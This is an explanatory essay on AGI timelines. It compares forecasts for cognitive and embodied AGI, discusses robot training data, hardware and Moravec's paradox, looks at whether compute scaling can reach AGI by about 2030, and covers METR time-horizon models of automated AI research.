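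## How much later is AGI if it must also do physical work?

A cognitive AGI could design a kitchen, order the parts and manage the budget, but somebody else would have to install it. An embodied AGI could install it too. Embodied AGI can't arrive before cognitive AGI, because it has to do everything cognitive AGI does plus physical work. Forecasters disagree about whether it will follow a few years or several decades later.

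The main definitions differ in whether an AI needs a body to meet them.

| Definition | Physical work required | A recent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task that workers do | 50% by 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| FAOL | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Metaculus, general AI | Assembling a model car | 50% by April 2030 (Metaculus users, December 2026) |
| LEAP's AGI | None | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 (LEAP experts, spring 2026) |
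| TED-AI | None | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |

Definitions of AGI that require physical work don't always have later dates. Metaculus users expect their AI, which must be able to build a model car, twenty years before LEAP's experts expect a system with no body. But the two groups disagree about AI in general, and building a model car is a tiny part of what people do with their hands. To isolate the effect of physical work, we need forecasts of both physical and non-physical tasks from similar people.

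### What researchers expected of robots

The AI Impacts surveys come close to this comparison. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, a few of them physical. Each respondent got four tasks at random, so the forecasts for different tasks come from comparable groups, though not from exactly the same people. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get a machine to do it within a year of trying.

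| Task | What the machine has to do | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Match the median clothing-store employee in quality and speed | 2033 or earlier |
| Build LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions, using a general-purpose robot | 2033 or earlier |
| Run a race | Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2033 or earlier |
| Wire a house | Install the wiring in a new home, with only the information an electrician would get | 2040 |
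| Write a research paper | Run a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Prove new theorems | Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 |
| Solve a famous problem | Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |

The researchers thought a robot would probably be able to wire a house five years before an AI could do publishable mathematics. But OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 24 years before the researchers expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, while robots were still learning to make beds. We can't use these answers to estimate how long embodied AGI will take to follow cognitive AGI, because the people who gave them mostly expected the physical tasks to come first.

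Between 2022 and 2023, among respondents who answered with years, the typical date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier. The date for surgeons moved about six years earlier, and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. The dates for laundry and LEGO tasks didn't clearly change. ChatGPT seems to have convinced many researchers that AI would soon be good at their own work, but not that it would soon be good at driving a truck.

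### What robots could do by late 2026

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, sent robots running its Helix 2.5 software into 30 homes they had never been in, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), or 237 of 420 (爱范儿, 2026, *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*). Figure collected no data in the homes beforehand, didn't adjust the software for them, and had the results judged blind.

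This is impressive for a robot in a stranger's house, but it is far from a usable housekeeper. If success at one chore doesn't affect the next, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time will complete three chores in a row about 18% of the time (0.56³). To do ten chores a day with a failure on only one day in twenty, it would have to succeed at each chore about 99.5% of the time (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95).

Robots do better when people choose the setting. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that an earlier Figure robot helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars, and that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since started work at the same factory. It also describes a robot loading a dishwasher for four minutes using only its own sensors, with no human help. In a factory, the same parts arrive in the same places every few minutes, whereas homes differ in their furniture, clutter and pets.

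Four minutes is also short compared with the length of tasks AI can do at a computer. By May 2026, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it published LEAP's AGI forecast. The difference is large, though the comparison is loose because the dishwasher figure is the robot's own working time and METR's is a person's.

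Companies are offering robot services before the robots reach near-perfect reliability. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that offers home cleaning by humanoid robots. A paid service could still rely on frequent human help, so we can't infer from its existence how close its robots are to replacing a cleaner.

### Too little data on movement

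Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had built up a comparable record of how people move their hands while they cook or tidy. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists high-quality training data among the things that will determine how fast robots improve, along with better simulation and understanding of the physical world.

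Figure's test supports this explanation unusually well because it included a comparison. The company also tested a version of the robots' software that was trained on the same examples of the chores, but not first on Index, a large dataset of human behaviour. That version succeeded 9% of the time. The hardware was identical, so the jump from 9% to 56% must come from the data. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, which suggests that the robots learned something more general than how to do those particular tasks.

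To gather more data, Figure aims to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*). Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. It also reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms after training only on video filmed from people's point of view.

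How far this will go depends on how much data each further improvement takes. Training on Index roughly halved the failure rate, from 91% to 44%. Reaching the 0.5% that our imaginary household wants would take six or seven more halvings. 爱范儿 reports that performance rose predictably as the dataset grew, much as it does for language models. If doubling the data halves the failures, Figure needs about 90 times as much data. If each halving takes ten times as much data, it needs about three million times as much, and paying people to film chores won't be enough. Someone who expects good household robots by 2030 is assuming something close to the first case, or better learning methods.

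Video may also leave out essential information about touch. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that people depend on touch for delicate work, and a film of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they squeeze. Figure's newer robots do have touch sensors in their fingertips, but folding towels and making beds take little delicacy, so the results from the 30 homes don't show whether Brooks is right.

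### Hardware, errors and slow tests

Robot bodies also cost money and wear out. Sacra says Figure's time in the car factory exposed reliability problems, especially with the electronics in the robots' forearms and wrists, and that the company redesigned these parts. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which forecasts employment in manual jobs, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky lists energy use, low speed, high cost, and poor perception and dexterity as reasons humanoids are still experimental. Another forecaster there expects real effects soon because robot makers are targeting these jobs.

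Wear matters for HLMI and FAOL because both require machines to be cheaper than people. Suppose a robot costs $50,000. If it lasts 10,000 working hours, the purchase price comes to $5 an hour, well below most wages in rich countries. If its wrists fail permanently after 1,000 hours, the price is $50 an hour, and a person is cheaper. With the same software, the robot would meet the definition in the first case but not the second. But hardware didn't hold Figure's robots at 9%, since the same machines reached 56% with better training.

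Mistakes also do more harm in the physical world. An AI trying to prove a theorem can fail a thousand times and lose only computing time, because a single correct proof is enough and software can check it. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has to get it right the first time. This helps explain how AI could solve famous mathematical problems in the same year that robots failed at nearly half their chores. Robots will therefore probably become useful earlier in jobs where a dropped object does no harm.

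Physical tests take time as well, though simulation saves much of that time for some skills. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the robot's lowest-level movement controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. If each ran at normal speed, one hour of training would give the robot about 23 years of experience. Figure varied the simulated conditions so widely that the controller also worked on real robots.

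Simulating a bedsheet or a tangle of cables is harder than simulating a robot's own legs. And a customer will want evidence from real homes. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no failures at all:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Figure ran 420 trials. Even if all of them had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 0.7%. A large fleet of robots can run such tests in parallel, so low failure rates should become easier to confirm as companies build more robots.

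### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so good that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems hard to people because they aren't very good at it.

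The survey respondents who expected robot electricians before AI mathematicians made the mistake Moravec warned about, and his paradox has predicted the order of events more accurately than they did.

Moravec's paradox is much less useful for estimating how long the lag will be. If the main obstacle is evolution's head start on movement, robots will need a huge amount of learning to catch up, even with good data. But the same pattern could also arise because people wrote down their reasoning and didn't record their movements. If so, the paradox should weaken once people record them. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% fits this data explanation, at least for simple chores. Threading wire through a wall would be a better test of Moravec's evolutionary explanation.

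### Could AI build its own robots?

If cognitive AGI arrives first, it can take over the work of improving robots from human engineers. Millions of AI workers could design better hands, write simulators and study every failure. For this reason, some forecasters expect the lag to be short even though robots are far behind today.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect physical production to take off in stages. First, AI would direct human workers, for instance by telling a novice through an earpiece which valve to turn. They argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the human workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. A later stage, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, is manufacturing with atomic precision.

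The first stage could transform the economy without meeting any definition of AGI that requires a body. HLMI requires "unaided machines", so a person with an earpiece doesn't qualify. A government that cares about output should therefore not assume that AI will start to change physical industry only when embodied AGI arrives.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical changes to come more slowly than the software changes. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. If robots had to become 16 times as efficient to match human workers, the four doublings would take between 4 and 16 years. Robots building robots is also a slower loop than AI improving AI, because building a factory takes longer than copying a program.

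Cognitive AGI should speed this up, but only the parts that consist of thinking. Let L be the number of years that human engineers would need to finish the job after cognitive AGI arrives, s the share of that time that goes on thinking, and k how many times faster AI does the thinking. If the physical work goes no faster than before, then

lag = L × (s / k + 1 − s)

Suppose L is 20 years and AI thinks 20 times as fast. If design and analysis take 90% of the time, the lag is 20 × (0.045 + 0.1), or about 3 years. If design and analysis take only 25%, and the rest goes on making parts, running tests and waiting for machines to wear out, the lag is 20 × (0.0125 + 0.75), or about 15 years. Faster AI would hardly shorten the lag in the second case, because the physical work alone takes 15 years.

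Nobody knows the value of s, and it can change. A good simulator turns physical tests into computation, as with Helix 02's movement controller, and AI could also direct people to run more tests in parallel. But the hardware failures in the car factory appeared only after the robots had been working for some time, and more intelligence might not have revealed them much sooner.

### Factories and materials

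Those who doubt that the lag will be short also point to the number of robots needed. A Metaculus forecaster says that eliminating 7 million jobs would take many robots, however capable each one is. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third. Many of the robots shipped in the third quarter went to theme parks, shops and other public places.

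Building 7 million robots would take about 109 years at 16,000 a quarter, or just under seven years if yearly output doubled every year. The calculation assumes one robot per job, but a robot that works nights could replace more than one person. Manufacturers can also convert existing factories, as Tesla is already doing with a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robots.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether output could grow much faster, doubling about every week, and where natural resources would limit that growth. Mines, power stations and chip factories would have to expand together, and a shortage in any of them could hold back the rest.

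But this dispute matters less for the date of AGI than it seems to. Binder's doubling time describes an economy that already has robots able to do every job. It can help estimate how fast such robots could spread, but is little help in estimating how long engineers will take to create the first ones. HLMI and FAOL are also about feasibility, not adoption. With a few hundred robots and a credible estimate of their running costs, a laboratory could show that machines can do every job cheaply enough, decades before there were enough robots to do all the work. The need for factories and materials would then delay the effects of embodied AGI much more than its arrival.

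Large fleets of robots would still affect the date. Mass production is how most machines become cheap, and both definitions have a price limit. Fleets also supply the data and testing that robots need to become reliable.

### Adding a lag to 2030

In a simplified, hypothetical example, a forecaster considers only four possible dates for cognitive AGI: 2028 (30%), 2030 (30%), 2036 (20%) and 2050 (20%). The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability rises from 30% to 60%.

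If the forecaster is sure that robots will take three more years, every date moves by three years and the median for embodied AGI is 2033. With a certain lag of 15 years it is 2045. Few people should be certain of either, so suppose the forecaster thinks the two lags equally likely, whenever cognitive AGI arrives. This gives eight possible dates:

| Cognitive AGI | Embodied AGI, 3-year lag | Embodied AGI, 15-year lag | Chance of each |
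|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 | 2043 | 15% |
| 2030 | 2033 | 2045 | 15% |
| 2036 | 2039 | 2051 | 10% |
| 2050 | 2053 | 2065 | 10% |

The cumulative chance is 15% by 2031, 30% by 2033, 40% by 2039 and 55% by 2043, so the median is 2043. That is thirteen years after the median cognitive date, although the average lag is only nine years. Forecasters who add an average robotics delay to a median cognitive date can therefore be off by several years.

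The result also depends on whether the lag tends to be short when cognitive AGI arrives early, as it might if the same fast progress drives both. Suppose the lag is three years if cognitive AGI arrives by 2030, and 15 years otherwise. There is then a 60% chance of embodied AGI by 2033, so the median moves earlier, to 2033. The lag could instead be shorter when cognitive AGI arrives late. If cognitive AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, human engineers will have had another twenty years to improve robots, and little of the work may be left.

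### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat cognitive AGI as a separate, earlier stage. Brooks has argued since the 1980s that intelligence grows out of sensing and acting. He built insect-like robots that got around without a detailed internal map, and suggested that a machine should use the world itself as its model. On this view, abstract thought depends on skills that animals developed by moving through their surroundings, and an AI without those skills will fail in ways that training on more text can't fix.

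Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a weaker claim. LeCun thinks an AI needs a learned model of the physical world, so that it can predict what its actions will do and plan accordingly. It could learn much of this from video, without having a body. LeCun likes to compare a language model with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, that makes

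16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much data as there is in all the text used to train a large language model. The child has learned how objects fall, spill and break, and the model has only read about it. The comparison is less telling than it looks, because much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and bytes don't measure how much there is to learn from something.

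The mathematical results of 2026 are a serious problem for the strong form of this view. AI systems without bodies solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so it is hard to maintain that they can't think abstractly. Brooks or LeCun could answer that understanding the physical world matters least in mathematics. That's a fair reply, but it weakens their view considerably, since much office work also consists of working with symbols on a screen.

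The weaker claim is more plausible for strict definitions. LEAP's AGI has to master every desk job, including those of architects and safety engineers, whose work involves judging how physical things will behave. If AI can't learn this from text, the last desk jobs will require the same advance that robots need. Embodied AGI might then come soon after cognitive AGI, because cognitive AGI would itself be late.

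Recent robots provide some evidence for both sides. Figure's robots improved greatly by watching people, as LeCun would expect. But Figure's Helix is a vision-language-action model, which combines images and language to decide how to move, so language seems to help robots too.

A forecaster who is unsure whether LeCun is right can account for that in their date for cognitive AGI. For example, they might give cognitive AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if AI needs no better model of the physical world than it already has, and a 10% chance if it needs a better one. With a 25% chance that LeCun is right, the overall chance by 2030 is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%. The forecaster's median for cognitive AGI would then fall after 2030, before adding any time for robots.

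## Will scaling present methods reach AGI by about 2030?

The year 2030 often comes up in arguments about cognitive AGI because the growth behind recent AI progress gets hard to sustain at about that time. Companies have multiplied the computing power, money and researchers devoted to AI every year, and they can't keep doing so for long. Either this growth produces AGI by about 2030, or progress slows and AGI takes longer.

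In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd argues that four things have driven recent progress. He thinks all four can keep growing until at least 2028 but can't keep up the present pace much beyond 2030.

### The four drivers

**Pretraining** is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Each year, spending grew 2.5-fold, chips became 1.3 times as powerful, and adapting them to AI work added another factor of about 1.3, which multiply to about 4.2. Researchers also reduce the computing power needed for the same result about tenfold every two years, or threefold a year. Combined with the fourfold growth in computing power, these savings increase "effective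 compute" 12-fold a year.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew about 300,000-fold. At 12-fold growth a year, it would grow about 250,000-fold in five years, so Todd expects a second jump of roughly the same size around 2028.

The threefold savings may be an overestimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The second jump would then come in 2029, only about a year later than with threefold savings. Their largest runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's computing power, so the result may not hold for large models.

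**Reinforcement learning** comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training adjusts it towards the reasoning that led to correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The method also eases any shortage of training data, because a model's correct solutions can help train its successor.

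Some of this growth can happen only once. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. If its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew fourfold a year, the compute used for reinforcement learning would have grown 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, it could grow little faster than the total.

**More computing power when answering** lets a model think for longer. OpenAI said its models produced over 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, while working towards the Navier–Stokes solution. A person thinking non-stop at 300 tokens a minute would need more than 600 years to produce as many.

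**Agent software** gives a model a memory, tools, and a loop in which it plans, acts, checks the result and revises the plan. Small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. Raising success per step from 90% to 99% raises success on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

Todd also expects at least one new driver by 2030, because researchers have found one every year or two. That is harder to check than the rest, but the four drivers he named have all kept working. Todd reviewed his early numbers in October 2026 and found that most of his errors were underestimates of the speed of progress.

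### What runs short

The figures here come from the updated 80,000 Hours article.

| Input | Where it stands | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, enough for a $10 billion training run | Another 100-fold increase after 2028 would cost trillions |
| Chips | AI takes about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips | After one more doubling, growth depends on new factories |
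| Electricity | AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 | Another tenfold increase would take 40% or more |
| Researchers | OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025 | Discoveries get harder, and the supply of talent is finite |

Chips look like the hardest limit. In March 2025 Todd thought TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, since phones still used most of its best capacity. By October 2026 there was room for only about one more doubling. New factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the advanced ones. Even at maximum output, ASML might only be able to support 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also became 30% more efficient every year, computing power would grow 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

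At the recent pace of 12-fold a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If computing power grew 1.56-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, the same gain would take about 3.2 years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power for experiments. If they improved only 1.5-fold a year, the gain would take nearly six years.

None of these limits is absolute. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it, and TSMC could invest far more if AI earned trillions. Growth could also stop sooner if China invaded Taiwan, because an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030.

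### Why the yearly chance falls

Imagine a forecaster who has no idea how much more effective compute AGI needs. They give an 8% chance to each of the next twelve tenfold increases, and 4% to anything beyond. The chance of AGI in a given year then depends on how quickly effective compute grows that year:

yearly chance = 8% × log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Period | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI per year | Chance by the end of the period |
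|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 12-fold | 8.6% | 17% |
| 2029–2031 | 4.7-fold | 5.4% | 33% |
| 2032–2040 | 2.3-fold | 3.0% | 60% |

The forecaster has no particular reason to think AGI is near, but still gives it almost three times the yearly chance of arriving before the slowdown as after it. The median arrival date is 2037, but would be 2032 if growth never slowed.

But this forecaster gives only a 28% chance by the end of 2030. The limits explain why the yearly chance should fall, but they don't by themselves make AGI by 2030 likely. Anyone who thinks it likely must also believe that AGI will arrive within about the next three and a half tenfold increases.

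Todd supports that belief with trends in what AI can do. In September 2026 models could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and the length of task they could complete had been doubling every four months. If that pace held, they would reach tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, after 5.8 more doublings, in the summer of 2028. At the seven-month doubling time seen before 2024, they would get there in early 2030. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the trend to steepen, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks may be able to do so over several months.

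In March 2025 he considered transformative AI by around 2030 and a slowdown roughly equally likely. In October 2026 he gave 40% to a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% to a slower one before 2036, and 30% to everything else, assuming no major pause. He says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

### Which event does this date?

80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, but the trends it extrapolates lead to something weaker. One trend leads to AI that can do month-long software tasks. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, and Todd guesses that AI earning that much could do most remote work. His fast scenario requires only that AI have transformative effects, which it might do by speeding up AI research before it can do most other jobs.

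Todd concedes that a model able to do year-long coding tasks, and messier work lasting days or weeks, wouldn't quite be AGI. Such a model could also fall well short of stricter definitions, such as LEAP's, which covers every desk occupation, or HLMI and FAOL, which include physical work. A forecaster could accept Todd's whole argument and still give a date in the 2040s for any of these definitions.

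### Has pretraining sped up?

In 2024 many people thought that training ever-bigger language models was ceasing to pay off. OpenAI published evidence on this in November 2026, in the form of its models' pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

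Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

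The change may be a one-off recovery. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026, around when the line bends, OpenAI's president described a new model as two years of research producing results all at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then quickly used its accumulated computing power and ideas. The total fall on METR's fitted lines averages about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one.

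Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This fits gw's explanation and also means that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

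Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Progress on measures of what finished models can do has sped up as well, though at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps both because of large-scale reinforcement learning.

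The claim that pretraining has stopped working now looks wrong. It is much less certain that loss will keep falling at the 2026 rate, since the fast decline covers less than a year at one company. Todd's argument depends only on pretraining still working, not on that rate continuing.

### Will it work where nobody can check the answer?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

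The 76% were judging current approaches rather than forecasting when AGI will arrive, and much depends on what counts as a current approach. Someone who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs alone wouldn't produce a strong mathematician could now claim to have been right, because reinforcement learning was also needed. Todd expects further new methods, so the 76% could be right about today's methods and AGI could still arrive by 2030.

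Todd considers a different objection the strongest. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, and much office work can't be checked that way. For example, nobody can tell within an hour whether a business strategy was good. AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and coding but remain an assistant elsewhere. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the engineer's total output rises only about 1.8-fold (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)).

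In 2026, AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so it can clearly produce results that weren't in its training data. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, so success with them is little evidence that AI can manage a project.

The evidence on messier work is thinner. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. It also quotes Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund and said in January 2026 that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was garbage after that. By May he said agents were doing in hours or days what took people with advanced degrees in finance weeks or months. Griffin's assessment changed a lot, but it is one executive's impression and not a measurement.

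Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Such a gap can grow even if both improve at the same rate. Suppose AI can do 16-hour tasks when the answers are checkable and one-hour tasks when they aren't, and both lengths double every four months. After a year the lengths are 128 hours and 8 hours, so the gap has grown from 15 hours to 120, although open-ended work is still 16 months behind.

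The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly the length of open-ended tasks AI can complete doubles. Starting from one hour at the end of 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029 if that length doubled every four months, and in 2034 if it doubled every year.

Another worry is that AI can't learn a job the way a new employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that most jobs require learning continually from little experience, and that AI may need a bigger breakthrough to do this. Todd replies that more pretraining and the ability to process more text at once might be enough. That could be true for jobs that someone can explain in documents, but his reply is less convincing for jobs that people learn mainly by doing.

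### The case for several decades

80,000 Hours calls Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. Erdil and Todd disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. In a podcast debate, Erdil guessed that it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running, but AI could do most remote work long before then.

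Other arguments for a long wait do concern capability. Innovation may come largely from making and using things across the whole economy. If so, AI confined to computers would contribute less to it than its intelligence suggests. AI might also need years of workplace data, which becomes available only after companies deploy it. Todd thinks most such obstacles can be overcome, but that they could push AGI into the late 2030s.

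Even if scaling present methods is enough to reach AGI, it could take decades. After 2031, at the growth rates in the table above, each tenfold increase in effective compute takes about 2.7 years. A forecaster who believes AGI needs ten more tenfold increases would expect it in about 2047. Erdil and Todd could agree about chips and electricity and still give dates many years apart, because neither knows how much effective compute AGI needs.

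Sarma and colleagues write that people who assume long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. In September 2026, AI could reliably complete three-hour tasks, well short of that threshold.

### AGI in a slow economy

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI affects the world. Companies have to redesign jobs, and regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. Their argument is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, so it doesn't contradict an early date for AGI.

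Most economists seem to expect modest effects too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the US economy. It used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, much like LEAP's, and counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

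| Forecast for the US economy | All things considered | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 2.5% (median in every group) | 3.5% by 2050 (economists) |
| Share of adults in the labour force | Small decline, in line with an ageing population | 55% by 2050, down from 62% |

AI would account for about half of the fall to 55%, or around 10 million lost jobs. Growth of 3.5% has precedents in the years after the Second World War. At that rate the economy would double in twenty years, whereas at 2.5% it would grow by 64%. In the fully automated economy that Binder describes, output doubles in about a year.

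Such low growth is hard to explain if machines could do most work as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists may expect decades of slow adoption, or shortages of energy and materials, and some may not have taken the scenario literally. Results from economic models vary just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a model of an economy after AGI in which productivity growth can exceed 18% a year.

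Agreement about AGI wouldn't end the experts' argument about long-run economic outcomes. In the survey, most of their disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

Slow adoption could still delay AGI, because revenue from customers pays for the next round of training. If companies took decades to adopt AI, revenue would level off long before it could fund training runs costing trillions. So far, growth has sped up instead. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold rate in the first nine months of 2026. But $10 trillion in revenue would equal almost a tenth of today's world output. Someone who expects the economy to carry on much as before should doubt that revenue will reach that level by 2030, and should therefore expect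 AGI later too.

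## What do models of automated AI research predict?

Growth in chips, electricity and staff will probably slow by about 2030, but AI could keep improving quickly if it took over the work of AI researchers. With enough chips, a company can run a hundred times as many copies of an AI researcher, but it can't hire good human researchers on that scale. The copies would find better ways to train AI, which would produce better AI researchers. People who think this feedback loop is strong expect cognitive AGI soon after AI can do AI research, perhaps within months.

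The AI Futures Project gives separate dates to three milestones along the way.

| Milestone | Test | What people may still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Choosing what to research, and most other work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Many jobs outside AI research |
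| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work |

Only TED-AI is a form of cognitive AGI. An AI could be excellent at running a research laboratory and still give poor tax advice, so someone who expects SAR in 2027 needs a further reason to expect AGI that year. The usual reason is that a SAR would soon design a successor that could do the remaining cognitive tasks.

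### Extrapolating the time horizon

At first, the AI Futures Project estimated the date of AC from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

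chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fall can be gradual, as with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The horizon also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

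METR's latest measurement, from May 2026, is an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait for a horizon of H hours is

months = d × log₂(H / 3.1)

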